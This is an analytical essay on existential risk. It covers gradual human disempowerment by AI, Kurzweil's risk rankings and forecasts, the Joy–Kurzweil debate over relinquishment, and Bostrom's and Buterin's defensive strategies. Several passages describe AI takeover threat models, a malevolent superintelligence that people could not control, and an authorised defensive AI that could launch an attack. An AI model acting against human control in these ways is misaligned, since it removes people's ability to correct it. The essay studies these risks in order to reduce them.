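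Kasirzadeh quotes Ord, who takes a catastrophe to be "a single decisive event" and not several events that are bad in sum. This definition is too narrow. If a hundred setbacks each destroyed 3% of the remaining expected value, less than 5% would be left. No single setback would have destroyed a large fraction, so by this definition humanity would have lost nearly everything without suffering an existential catastrophe. It makes more sense to count the whole series as one catastrophe, as historians do with a war or a famine.

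In Kasirzadeh's main example, set in 2040, AI-generated propaganda and fake evidence have made public debate almost impossible. Criminals break into household devices and use them to attack power grids, small laboratories use AI to design pathogens, and governments watch everyone. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% own more than 70% of the world's wealth. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, people no longer trust official information, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

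The collapse in this story is sudden, but it follows a gradual weakening that lets an attack end civilisation when a healthier society might have survived it. The story explains why civilisation would collapse much better than it explains why it would never recover. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without causing unrecoverable loss, and replies that today's world is far more interconnected, as COVID-19 showed. This is a good reason to expect a collapse to spread everywhere, but a weaker reason to expect it to be permanent, because a blackout, like a pandemic, would leave the survivors most of what they needed to rebuild.

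Critics could also object that a model with so many interacting causes predicts nothing. Kasirzadeh answers that the complexity is real, and that governments should monitor how harms in different areas combine, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system. But regulators need to know what level of damage is dangerous, and Kasirzadeh leaves setting those thresholds to later work.

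Liu and colleagues had made a more general argument of this kind, not limited to AI. They borrow a formula from the study of natural disasters:

existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure.

A hazard is an external source of danger, vulnerability is a weakness in the society it strikes, and exposure is the contact between them. An earthquake is dangerous only if it strikes buildings or institutions too weak to withstand it. Liu and colleagues think researchers have concentrated on spectacular hazards and neglected vulnerability and exposure. If a society is fragile enough, even a minor shock could bring it down, which they call a "boring apocalypse".

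Vulnerabilities differ in how people come to have them. Some come with being human, such as the need for a constant supply of food. Others exist because people have failed to act, for example by not building a defence against asteroids. Careless action creates others, such as electricity grids so centralised that a solar storm could disable them. People also keep some vulnerabilities on purpose. For example, a nuclear power that plans to launch its missiles as soon as it detects an attack accepts a greater danger of accidental war to deter its enemies.

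The formula is a useful reminder that societies can become safer without eliminating every hazard. It can't be used to calculate anything, since its factors have no units, and it has no term for recovery. Liu and colleagues accept that even a very fragile society needs some trigger before it collapses, so their account, like Kasirzadeh's, still ends in a disaster, though perhaps a small one.

### Gradual disempowerment

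Kulveit and colleagues describe a loss that might need no trigger. Their argument has six steps.

1. Economies, governments and cultures broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People influence these systems deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy. They also influence them without trying, because the systems can't run without human work and thought.
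3. If AI does more of that work, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where an organisation already profits from harming people, AI will help it to do so more effectively.
5. A loss of influence in one area spreads to others. Companies can use their wealth to shape the law, for instance, and then use the law to become wealthier.
6. In the end, people can no longer command resources or affect important decisions, and may even be unable to feed themselves.

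A modern government gets much of its revenue from taxing workers, so it has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and employed. It also needs people to staff its offices and armed forces, and most of the population to obey the law without being forced. Workers can strike, officials can resign and taxpayers can protest, which gives them some power between elections and in countries without them. If AI companies paid most of the tax and AI systems did most of the work, a government would lose much less by ignoring its citizens.

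This could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner wanted. A company that kept people in charge of every decision might lose business to a faster competitor that didn't, so managers who disliked the trend could feel obliged to follow it.

How bad the result would be depends on how far the process goes. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may live comfortably but have a small and shrinking share of wealth and influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet their basic needs. Absolute disempowerment would be a catastrophe on almost any view. Whether relative disempowerment would be one depends on how much people value governing themselves and on what the systems in charge did with the future.

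States that live on oil revenue offer a partial test. *Position* (2026), which argues for taxing AI before governments lose the incentive to do so, compares a future AI economy with Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, and claims that most people in such countries live in abject poverty because the state doesn't need their labour. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where the state has spent oil money on jobs, schools and hospitals for its citizens. But it has given them little say in how they are governed, so these countries are a fair example of relative disempowerment. Norway, which also has plenty of oil, has remained a democracy. It had strong democratic institutions before it discovered the oil, which suggests that a government's need for taxes and labour is not the only thing that keeps it answerable. The test is only partial because even oil states depend on human police and soldiers.

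### Would people let it happen?

Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues for treating the public as onlookers. He argues that their scenarios contain only feedback that makes matters worse, whereas people who feel threatened usually push back. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising. He also expects AI to spread at different speeds in the United States, the European Union and China, because their laws and institutions differ so much. That would make a permanent, worldwide loss of control less likely.

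The point about different speeds is strong, since a country that kept its institutions could show others how to recover theirs. The history of protest is less encouraging. The British government sent thousands of soldiers against the machine-breakers and made machine-breaking punishable by death, and the machines stayed. Jedlička's more recent example is the 2023 strike by American screenwriters, which won limits on the use of AI. The strike worked because the studios needed writers, and Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose that kind of power. Protest is therefore most likely to succeed if it comes early.

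Jedlička accepts that a revolt could fail and strengthen the existing order, perhaps permanently, and that society could drift towards disempowerment for a long time before anyone rebelled. His argument makes a smooth decline less plausible, but a decline interrupted by unsuccessful revolts would be just as permanent.

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on the legal liability of AI agents, responds to the worry that AI will disempower people by arguing that they will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that people could keep all these rights and still lose power. Each time an institution bypasses human judgement because it is slow and expensive, fewer people learn to exercise it, until nobody has the expertise or standing to challenge what the machines decide. The paper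 offers this as a theory and doesn't show that it has happened anywhere. Still, it identifies a real gap in the first paper's argument, because the right to vote on AI policy gives people little control if no voter or official can tell what a policy would do.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* makes three further criticisms. The first is a guess that gradual disempowerment is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power among a few people or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong aims. The paper also suggests that people could deal with the problems as they emerged. Finally, it argues that handing decisions to AI could be good, because people are often selfish and incompetent, and a system that shared their aims might govern better.

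The last criticism is right that delegation is not in itself a loss. People already delegate to doctors and civil servants. But they can dismiss a civil servant who turns out badly, and it would be reckless to give up that power before knowing how well AI governs. Meeting problems as they appear works only while people can still do something about them. AI advisers might help by warning their users early, but a warning alone would not let one company slow down while its competitors carried on.

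### When recoverable harms stop being recoverable

A chain of harms becomes irreversible when it destroys people's ability to repair the damage. Suppose we could measure the strength of a society's institutions, *S*, on a scale from 0 to 100, and that people restore *S* × (100 − *S*) / 500 points a year. They restore little when *S* is high, because little is broken, or when *S* is low, because few people can help. Repair is fastest when *S* is 50, at five points a year.

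If AI does four points of damage a year, institutions settle at a strength of about 72. A crisis that knocks them down to 30 is terrible but recoverable, because people then restore 4.2 points a year. If it knocks them down to 25, people restore only 3.75 points a year, so institutions keep declining and never recover. Kasirzadeh describes roughly this process. If the damage rises above five points a year, institutions fail from any starting strength, even without a crisis, which is closer to what Kulveit and colleagues argue.

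Even at 25 the loss is not yet permanent. If people could reduce the damage to three points a year, repair would outpace it and institutions would recover. The institutions are lost for good only if nobody can reduce the damage either. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly defines people as permanently disempowered if they have lost their influence over important decisions and will never have a realistic way to get it back.

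Nobody has measured these quantities for a real society, and Kulveit and colleagues do not identify the tipping points. Governments can still tax, restrict or ban AI systems, so the second part of the definition is clearly not met.

### Which social problems are existential?

If small harms can add up to an existential catastrophe, the category may seem to include every serious social problem. A category that wide would no longer help anyone decide what to do first. Liu and colleagues come close to welcoming it. They hope their scheme will raise "otherwise mundane considerations" in politics and economics to the level of existential risks, and their list of things that make humanity vulnerable or exposed includes overfishing, distrust of governments and the habit of shaking hands.

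Kasirzadeh is more careful and says that not all social risks are existential. One can keep the category narrow by separating the catastrophe from its contributing causes. The catastrophe is still the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential, however slowly it happens. A social problem contributes to existential risk to the extent that it makes this loss more likely. If inequality raised the chance of this loss from 10% to 10.01%, it would be a very minor contributing cause, and the main reason to reduce it would be the harm it does to people now. If replacing human police with machines raised the chance from 10% to 12%, its contribution would be 200 times as large.

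Nobody can estimate such figures with any confidence, so in practice people have to ask the simpler question of whether a problem weakens the means of correcting other problems. Biased hiring software does harm, but its victims can sue, journalists can expose it and legislators can ban it. A court system in which no human could overrule the software would be much more dangerous, even if most of its judgments were fair, because people would lose one way of correcting other mistakes.

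### Telling a permanent loss from ordinary change

When people adapt to new machines, they often lose skills without losing control. Few drivers can repair a modern engine, but they can find a mechanic, sue the manufacturer or vote for stricter safety rules. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) compares this with democracy, in which citizens leave lawmaking to representatives but must still be able to understand, criticise and replace them. Not everyone has to be an expert on AI, but some people must be able to build the systems, others must be able to interpret them, those affected must be able to challenge them, and institutions must be able to change them.

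Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring human influence directly, for example by tracking how much of the economy's output comes from AI. A rising share would not by itself show that a society was losing control, because the share would also rise in a prosperous society that remained in control. Evidence about whether people can still change course is more useful.

| Evidence | Ordinary adaptation | Accumulating loss |
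| --- | --- | --- |
| An AI system performs badly | Its users replace it or go back to human staff | They keep it because nobody else can do the work |
| Most voters want a restriction on AI | Legislators pass it and companies comply | It repeatedly fails, or passes and changes nothing |
| Public revenue depends less on workers | Public services and political rights hold up | Governments cut both, and protests have less effect |
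| A series of similar crises | Recovery takes about as long each time, or less | Each recovery takes longer and is less complete |

None of these signs is conclusive alone. Legislatures ignored majorities long before AI, and one slow recovery may be bad luck. A pattern across several countries and many years would be much stronger evidence, but by then it might be too late to act. Institutions could get some of the evidence sooner by testing themselves. A hospital, tax office or court could switch off its AI systems for a few days and see whether its staff could still do the work. If they couldn't, there would still be time to train them.

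## How does Ray Kurzweil rank the dangers?

The American inventor Ray Kurzweil is one of the best-known optimists about technology, but he also thinks it could destroy humanity. The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right—Sort Of* describes how he built a computer that composed piano music while he was at school, and later developed a flatbed scanner, a reading machine for blind people and a synthesizer that imitated orchestral instruments. He is best known for his books about the Singularity, his name for the merging of human and artificial intelligence, which he expects by 2045.

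His optimism depends on the claim that information technology improves exponentially, whereas most people expect progress to continue at its present pace. Kurzweil (2005) used the Human Genome Project as an example in *An Exponentially Expanding Future From Exponentially Shrinking Technology*, a talk at the Council on Foreign Relations. Ten years into the fifteen-year project, scientists had read only 2% of the genome, and critics thought they would never finish in time. But the amount they read was doubling every year, and it takes only seven doublings to get from 1% to more than 100%.

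### Confident, optimistic or merely hopeful

In January 2007 the website Edge asked thinkers what they were optimistic about. In *I'm Confident About Energy, the Environment, Longevity, and Wealth*, Kurzweil (2007) placed optimism on a scale between confidence and hope, and sorted his expectations into three grades.

- He was *confident* that information technology would solve the problems that then preoccupied people within twenty years. He discussed energy, disease and poverty.
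- He was *optimistic, but not necessarily confident*, that humanity would get through without an existential catastrophe.
- He was *hopeful, but not necessarily optimistic*, that there would be no repeat of the attacks of 11 September 2001, or anything worse.

Kurzweil's grades measure how likely he thinks a good outcome is, not how much people would lose if he were wrong. So he can be surer of avoiding the end of humanity than of avoiding an attack like the one in 2001, which killed about 3,000 people. A driver can likewise be surer of surviving the year than of getting through it without a dent in the car.

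Part of this order follows from logic. Kurzweil's third grade covers attacks "at that or greater scale", which includes any attack that kills everyone, so nobody could consistently be surer of avoiding every large attack than of avoiding the very worst ones. For example, if there is a 40% chance of at least one large attack in the next twenty years, and a 1% chance that it would prove existential, the chance of an existential attack is 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.004, or 0.4%. The same reasoning doesn't apply to a nuclear war between governments, so his ranking of that danger is a judgement about probability.

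The grades therefore don't show which danger deserves more attention. A 40% chance of 3,000 deaths means 1,200 expected deaths, while a 0.4% chance of killing eight billion people means 32 million. Kurzweil seems to accept this, since he wants nuclear weapons and engineered viruses given higher priority even though he expects humanity to survive them.

### What he means by "existential"

Kurzweil never defines "existential" in the essay, although Bostrom had published a definition five years earlier. He puts nuclear weapons and engineered viruses in one group and attacks like those of 2001 in another. This suggests a contrast between disasters that could end humanity and disasters it would survive, though he does not say so.

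Kurzweil names two existential threats. The first is the world's stock of nuclear weapons, which he says is large enough "to destroy all mammalian life on this planet" and still on a hair trigger. The second is a virus that a group or an individual could alter to be deadlier, more contagious or slower to show symptoms, so that it spread before anyone noticed. Both examples, and his phrase about whether "we will make it through", fit a definition based on extinction. He doesn't mention a permanent dictatorship or a collapse without recovery, so we can't tell whether he would count them as existential threats.

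His claim about nuclear weapons is too strong. The RAND study and the famine modelling suggest that some people would survive, and small mammals would probably do better than people. Nuclear war may therefore count as an existential risk only if the definition is broader than extinction.

His second example also shows that similar attacks can fall into different grades. The same terrorists, with the same intentions, might release a virus that kills 10,000 people or one that kills nearly everyone. The grade would depend only on the biology of the virus and the response to it.

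AI isn't on Kurzweil's list, but he may have meant to include it. He writes that "all of these technologies have existential downsides", and the technologies he has just praised include nanotechnology and powerful computing. He had also discussed the danger from AI in public in 2005.

### The war that did not stop progress

Kurzweil came closer to explaining what makes a disaster survivable in a lecture he gave in Vermont in July 2005. In the published version, *How We Can Manage Our Way Through the Intertwined Promise and Peril* (Kurzweil, 2006), he said that fifty million people died in the Second World War. (Other estimates are as high as 75 million.) Yet he thought that this and the century's other wars had not slowed technological progress and had, if anything, accelerated it.

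His evidence is a chart of how much computing power a given sum could buy. It runs from the punched-card machines used for the 1890 American census, through the codebreaking machines of the Second World War and the vacuum-tube computer that predicted Eisenhower's election in 1952, to modern chips. The curve rises smoothly through two world wars and the Depression.

One could say that humanity has survived a disaster if technology continues to advance afterwards, though Kurzweil doesn't offer this as a definition of recovery. The test has some merit because people can't keep designing better computers without food, schools, factories and trade. Decades of progress are therefore good evidence that civilisation has not collapsed.

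However, the test can be wrong in both directions. Technology could keep advancing under a regime that had destroyed most of what makes the future worth having. Nazi Germany used slave labour to build the first long-range ballistic missiles. A permanent world dictatorship would therefore pass the test if its surveillance improved every year. A collapse that took 5,000 years to reverse would fail it for nearly all that time, although humanity would lose only a small part of its future.

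A worldwide curve also does not show who recovers. Computing advanced after 1945 largely in the United States, where the war had left the factories and universities intact. The Jewish communities that the Nazis destroyed in Poland and Lithuania never recovered. A chart of computer prices cannot show that loss, or whether technology would have kept advancing if the war had damaged every industrial country equally.

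The wartime progress Kurzweil points to also included nuclear weapons, so a disaster that speeds up technology may leave its survivors facing a worse danger. Kurzweil would not deny this, since he said in the same lecture that this century's technologies would multiply people's destructive impulses as well as their creative ones.

### How his view of AI changed

In the 2005 lecture, Kurzweil expected three technological revolutions, in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. By robotics he mainly meant AI at or above the human level. He thought each revolution could help with the dangers of the one before. Tiny machines in the bloodstream could destroy engineered viruses, and intelligent systems could defeat hostile tiny machines. But he could think of nothing that would protect people from an AI more intelligent than they were, and he called this "the most daunting challenge". He said people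 could not do much about such a system if it were bent on destroying them.

Kurzweil's answer was to improve the civilisation that would produce the AI. He expected people to merge with intelligent machines rather than face them as a separate species, so he hoped a society committed to democracy, openness and the free exchange of information would pass those values on. He admitted this was not foolproof, but thought it was the best anyone could do.

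Kurzweil said less about AI that November, when he spoke at the Council on Foreign Relations about his new book, *The Singularity Is Near*. Asked about the most dangerous technologies, he described engineered viruses as an existential risk "we have today". He gave AI one sentence, saying that a malevolent AI more intelligent than people was "obviously a danger". Timing seems to explain the difference, because he expected the dangers of genetics to arrive first, then those of nanotechnology, and then those of AI. This may also be why he left AI out of the 2007 essay, which named two threats that already existed.

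By 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk had warned publicly about AI. Kurzweil replied in TIME that if AI became an existential threat, "it won't be the first one". He recalled hiding under his school desk during the civil-defence drills of the 1950s, and noted that humanity had since also lived with the threat of engineered viruses. He was reassured too by the long decline in violence and by the safety rules biologists adopted after a conference at Asilomar, California, in 1975. He expected AI to reach the human level by 2029, which he thought left enough time to agree on ethical standards.

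In this reply Kurzweil treats AI like the older dangers, although in 2005 he had explained why it was different. Having survived those dangers is therefore weak evidence that people could control something more intelligent than themselves. He still took the danger seriously, telling Lev-Ram (2017), in *Why Futurist Ray Kurzweil Isn’t Worried About Technology Stealing Your Job*, that biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI were all potentially existential risks.

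Kurzweil (2024) is more worried in a later article, *The Promise and Peril of AI*, adapted from his book *The Singularity Is Nearer*. He warns that countries will have strong reasons to race for superintelligence, because it could be decisive in war and very profitable. In a race they might neglect alignment, the work of making an AI's aims match people's aims. He also thinks that people will not fully understand most of a superintelligence's decisions, however well it explains them. He compares this with Go, where even the world's best player could not entirely grasp the strategy of a program far above the human level.

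Even the idea of human control becomes unclear in his account. If people authorise an AI to stop an incoming nuclear attack, they have to decide how much freedom to give it, and a system that could stop the attack could also launch one. He expects people to connect their brains to computers from the 2030s, after which it may be hard to say which decisions are human.

He has also changed what he says about who controls AI. In 2014 he wrote that AI was already in the hands of one or two billion people, and gave this as a reason not to fear it. In 2024 he wrote that people should *work toward* a world in which its powers are widely shared.

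He nevertheless remains "cautiously optimistic", for three main reasons. Companies have to sell each step towards superintelligence, so they have an incentive to make it useful to people. AI will reflect human values because it grows out of human society and, in an important sense, "will *be* us". And people have shown with nuclear weapons that they can hold back from using a terrible technology.

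Each reason is weaker than it looks. Buyers reward products that serve them, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that competition can also push companies to remove people from decisions, even when nobody wants the overall result. An AI that reflects human society could inherit its cruelty as well as its ideals. The New Republic quotes the historian Lewis Mumford, who expected intelligent machines to resemble the human mind, "partly rational, partly cretinous, partly demonic". It also criticises Kurzweil for trusting governments and companies too much, and for showing little concern that they might use AI to entrench their power. That could lead to a permanent dictatorship, which his 2007 list doesn't include.

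The nuclear precedent is also doubtful. No one has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945, and restraint is surely part of the reason, but luck may be too. In 2007 Kurzweil himself listed nuclear weapons as a continuing existential threat. Nuclear restraint also relied on a few governments choosing not to launch missiles they controlled, so it shows little about what to do with a system that might act without anyone's order.

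### How his forecasts turned out

Kurzweil's forecasts about energy, health and poverty are easier to check than his optimism about survival because he gave them dates. *Ray Kurzweil responds to John Brockman’s “The Edge” Annual Question of 2007* (Kurzweil, 2007), which reprints the essay, dates it to January 2007. His ten-year forecasts were therefore due by January 2017, and his twenty-year forecasts are due by January 2027.

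| Forecast | Due | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Solar power meets all energy needs, without fossil fuels | 2027 | In 2024 solar panels supplied about 7% of the world's electricity, and less than 2% of all the energy people used |
| Energy needs triple | 2027 | They had risen by roughly a quarter by 2024 |
| People can build large objects atom by atom | 2027 | Nobody has built a general-purpose machine that does this |
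| Genetic technologies become a thousand times more powerful | 2017 | The cost of reading a human genome fell from about $10 million to little more than $1,000 |
| People are far better able to "turn off disease and aging" | 2017 | American life expectancy rose by less than a year |
| Asia's poverty rate falls by 90% | 2017 | Extreme poverty fell by about that much in East Asia, but by clearly less in South Asia |

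Kurzweil's solar forecast will fail by a wide margin, although his growth rate was nearly right. He wrote that solar power supplied one part in a thousand of the world's energy and that its share doubled every two years, so ten doublings would take it to 100%. On that curve, it should have supplied about half of all energy by the start of 2025. The output of solar panels grew more than 250-fold between 2007 and 2024, or about eight doublings in 17 years, which is very close to his rate. His main mistake was the starting point, since solar panels supplied less than a tenth of the share he gave.

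Even if the doubling continued, solar panels could not meet all the world's energy needs until the mid-2030s. The doubling will probably slow before then, because people also have to store power for the night and replace furnaces, ships and aircraft that burn fuel. Kurzweil was also wrong about the method. In 2005 he dismissed existing solar panels as heavy, inefficient and expensive, and expected nanotechnology to replace them, but most of the growth came from steadily cheaper silicon panels of the same basic kind.

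The cost of sequencing a genome fell several thousandfold in ten years, more than Kurzweil had forecast, but cheap genome data did not bring control over disease. In the 2005 talk he expected people to overcome cancer, heart disease and diabetes within about 15 years, and all three still kill millions of people a year. His example was a Pfizer drug designed to block a single enzyme involved in hardening of the arteries. The company abandoned it in December 2006, a month before the Edge essay, because more patients were dying with the drug than without it. Scientists understood the enzyme but did not foresee how the drug would affect the rest of the body.

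Kurzweil still thinks medicine can overcome ageing. According to TIME, he said in 2024 that medical research was giving people back about four months of life for every year they lived, a net loss of about eight months, and that the gain would eventually pass twelve months.

Kurzweil's poverty forecast contains an arithmetic error. He reported that poverty in Asia had halved in ten years and would fall by 90% in the next ten "at current rates", but at a constant rate it would only have halved again. Poverty in East Asia did fall by close to 90%, though economists usually credit China's farm reforms, factories and exports more than the falling price of computing, which Kurzweil considered the cause.

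The prediction Kurzweil was least confident about has the best record so far. He was only hopeful that no terrorist attack would kill as many people as the attacks of 2001, and none has in the nearly twenty years since the essay. One such attack tomorrow would end that record, so it doesn't show that he should have been more confident.

### What the forecasts imply about survival

Kurzweil's record on solar power or genomes is poor evidence about existential risk, because he was making a different kind of prediction. In his 2005 lecture, he compared technological progress to a gas, whose pressure is very predictable even though the path of any one molecule is not. Likewise, he said he could predict what computing would cost in five years, but that nobody could tell whether Google's share price would rise or which wireless standard would win.

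An existential catastrophe would be a single event, like the path of one molecule, and it could destroy the system that makes the average predictable. Thousands of engineers can fail without changing the trend in computer prices, because thousands of others carry on. If one laboratory released a virus that killed everyone, the success of all the other laboratories would not make up for it. Kurzweil's distinction between single events and averages therefore supports his decision to put survival in a lower grade than progress.

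Humanity's survival since 2007 also doesn't show that his optimism was right. Suppose one person thought the chance of an existential catastrophe in twenty years was 1% and another thought 20%. Survival was 99% likely on the first view and 80% likely on the second. Someone who initially found the two views equally plausible should now give the first a probability of 0.99 / (0.99 + 0.80), or about 55%. Even this small increase from 50% may be too large, because only survivors can make the calculation.

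His record does matter indirectly, because the dangers depend on the technologies he makes predictions about. He told Lev-Ram that 86% of his predictions for 2009 were correct, though he graded them himself. The New Republic is otherwise sceptical but agrees that many of his long-range claims about computing power have been remarkably accurate. That makes his early warnings about powerful AI more credible.

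Kurzweil's forecasts have been much less reliable where progress depends on human bodies, power grids or governments. A laboratory can use a cheaper chip at once, but a medicine needs years of trials and a new energy system takes decades to build. If this pattern continues, AI could become dangerous roughly when he expected, while the medical and political advances he was counting on come late. In that case, fast progress in computing would be a reason to be less optimistic about existential risk.

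## Can defences keep up with dangerous technologies?

Kurzweil's optimism about survival depends on defences improving as fast as the weapons they have to stop. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, thought they would not, and wanted people to give up the most dangerous technologies. Their dispute began in a hotel bar in 1998, where Joy heard Kurzweil say that people would become robots or fuse with them. Kurzweil gave Joy part of his next book, and after reading it Joy felt sure that Kurzweil was understating the dangers.

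### Joy's case for giving up some technologies

In his Wired essay *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics were more dangerous than the weapons of the twentieth century. Engineered organisms and self-replicating machines can make many copies of themselves, whereas a bomb explodes only once. Nuclear weapons also require rare materials and closely guarded information. Joy expected the new technologies to require neither, so a few people with the right knowledge might do as much damage as a state.

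Joy considered building a shield against each danger and rejected the idea. Drexler had proposed a kind of immune system for the biosphere, made of tiny machines that would hunt down dangerous replicators. Joy replied that nothing could prevent such a system from attacking the biosphere, as a person's immune system sometimes attacks the body. He thought shields against engineered organisms and robots would come too late and have side effects at least as dangerous as the threats.

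Joy's remaining option was relinquishment, by which he meant "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". As a precedent, he cited the United States' decision to abandon biological weapons unilaterally. These weapons were hard to develop but easy to copy, so by developing them the United States would have created a threat to itself. The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972.

The precedent is weaker than Joy suggests. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly ran a biological weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Joy recognised that verification would be difficult, especially where forbidden work closely resembles legitimate work. He thought it would take inspections on an unprecedented scale, some loss of privacy, and scientists willing to report wrongdoing despite serious personal consequences.

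### Kurzweil's reply

Kurzweil agreed with Joy about the dangers and often defended him against people who thought them impossible, but he disagreed about the remedy. *Promise and Peril* (Kurzweil, 2000) gives most of his reasons, and *Are We Becoming an Endangered Species* (Kurzweil, 2001) adds others. His argument has five premises.

1. A ban on a whole field would not work. Nanotechnology, for example, comes from countless separate efforts to make things smaller. Only a totalitarian government could stop them all, and under any other government the work would go underground, where terrorists might have the expertise to themselves.
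2. A ban would give up large benefits, including new treatments for cancer and ways to relieve the poverty of billions of people.
3. Defences improve along with weapons. Future weapons look unbeatable only to someone who imagines them attacking today's unprepared world.
4. Computer viruses show that a technological "immune system" can contain something that copies itself. The viruses became more sophisticated, as pessimists had predicted, but they did not destroy the networks they live in.
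5. People will try harder against deadlier threats. Computer viruses rarely kill anyone, so the response to them has been fairly relaxed.

Kurzweil concluded that people should keep developing these technologies and spend much more on protection. He proposed that the United States match every dollar it spent on new technology with a dollar for defending against that technology's dangers.

He also accepted what he called fine-grained relinquishment, and supported a guideline against building machines that can replicate in the natural environment. He liked another safeguard, the "broadcast architecture", in which a machine has to get its copying instructions from a secure central server, so that its operators could stop it from multiplying. The recent agreement among many scientists not to create mirror bacteria is a similarly narrow relinquishment.

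The two men therefore agreed more than their reputations as optimist and pessimist suggest. In 2005 they co-wrote an article in the New York Times criticising the American government for publishing the genome of the 1918 influenza virus. They still disagreed about how much people should give up, and about whether defences could deal with the rest.

### When a defence comes too late

Even if Kurzweil is right that defences improve, they could arrive too late. Bostrom expected a destructive nanobot to be easier to build than a defence against it, so there would probably be a period when the weapon existed and the defence did not. If this period lasted ten years, with a 2% chance each year that somebody used the weapon to cause an existential catastrophe, the chance of catastrophe over the whole period would be 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. If the defence arrived after three years, the chance would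 be about 6%.

A defence against existential threats also has to be far more reliable than one against computer viruses. A virus that gets through damages some machines, and the defence can then be improved. Bostrom points out that with a destructive nanobot that can replicate in the wild, "even a single breach could be terminal". If a defence stops 99.9% of attacks, the chance that at least one of a thousand attacks succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

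The computer industry learned to stop viruses by studying the attacks it suffered. Bostrom's warning about trial and error applies to existential threats, since nobody could learn from an attack that ended humanity, and smaller outbreaks might not resemble it.

In his 2005 lecture, Kurzweil came close to conceding this. He described nanobots that spread thinly through the biosphere unnoticed and then, on a signal, multiply everywhere at once. He estimated that they could destroy the biosphere in about 90 minutes. Nobody could design a defence in that time, so one would have to be in place already. He added that a defence made of self-replicating machines, spread across the world in advance, would look like the first stage of the attack.

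### Between stopping and racing

Bostrom proposed *differential technological development*, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, particularly those that protect against other technologies. He thought people probably could not stop a technology with large commercial potential, but could influence the order in which technologies arrive. In biotechnology, this would mean speeding up vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective equipment and sensors, and delaying biological weapons and the means of spreading them. In the example above, delaying the weapon by seven years would reduce the danger as much as getting the defence seven years sooner.

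This approach also shows when a partial ban is good enough. Bostrom mentions chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. If a few factories break a ban on them, they do a little damage, but the ban still prevents most of it. But a ban on self-replicating weapons might fail completely if one laboratory broke it.

It is hard to tell which technologies are defensive. The mousepox accident came from an attempt to control a pest, and research on how a virus evades a vaccine may help both the people improving the vaccine and someone who wants to defeat it. Bostrom counts a development as neutral if it helps attack and defence equally, but people may not know which it will help more until they have made it.

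His most debatable example is superintelligence. He wanted it developed early because it could speed up the work on nanotechnology and so shorten the period without a defence. He argued that people would have to face the dangers of superintelligence at some point anyway. But those dangers depend a great deal on whether people have first learned how to control such a system. Most researchers also now worry more about AI than about nanobots, so hurrying AI to protect against nanobots looks like a bad trade.

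Stopping technology permanently is not a safe alternative under Bostrom's definition, because humanity would lose most of its potential if it never reached technological maturity. Postponing a dangerous line of research for twenty years would do serious harm, since patients who might have been cured would die, but humanity could still do the research later. Kurzweil's appeal to lost benefits is therefore a strong argument against permanent bans on whole fields, but a much weaker one against temporary or narrow bans.

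In 2019 Bostrom asked what would happen if a discovery made mass destruction easy. He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on his paper, describes a white ball as a technology that greatly improves human welfare and a black ball as one that "by default destroys the civilization that invents it." Nuclear weapons turned out to need uranium or plutonium that is very hard to produce. If it had been physically possible to make them in a kitchen from common materials, no one could have stopped everyone who wanted to destroy a city from getting one.

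Nick Bostrom's *vulnerable world hypothesis* is that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". By this he means the present situation, in which governments cannot reliably prevent small groups from doing terrible things, no institution can reliably solve global problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would cause mass destruction if they could. Making a vulnerable world safe would require much stronger policing, able to stop attacks before they happen, and much stronger global governance.

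The devastation he has in mind need not be existential. *Civilizational vulnerabilities*, a summary of the paper, gives the threshold as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a drop in global economic output of more than 50% that lasts longer than a decade. Fifteen per cent of today's population is about 1.2 billion people, and humanity would very probably recover from losing that many.

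Surveillance on that scale could do more lasting harm than the disaster it is meant to prevent, because it could make a dictatorship permanent. A society that accepted a 5% chance of such a dictatorship to rule out a disaster at Bostrom's threshold would be taking on an existential risk to avoid a recoverable catastrophe. Accepting that risk would make more sense if the technology could kill everyone, so the decision should depend on which kind of black ball people expect.

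Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wants protection without that concentration of power. He calls his position d/acc, short for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration" (*d/acc*, 2025). He is enthusiastic about technology in general and wants to speed it up, but he favours inventions that help people defend themselves over those that help them do harm. His enthusiasm does not extend to superintelligent AI, which he fears could kill or permanently disempower humanity if people build it the wrong way.

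Buterin's earlier essay on the subject inspired Entrepreneur First, a firm that helps people found technology companies, to set up a special programme for start-ups, according to 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation that interviewed him. Companies can readily sell air filters or security software because the buyers get much of the protection. Protection against human extinction is harder to sell because it is a public good, so governments would probably have to pay for the most important defences.

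### COVID-19 and the response "in a matter of days"

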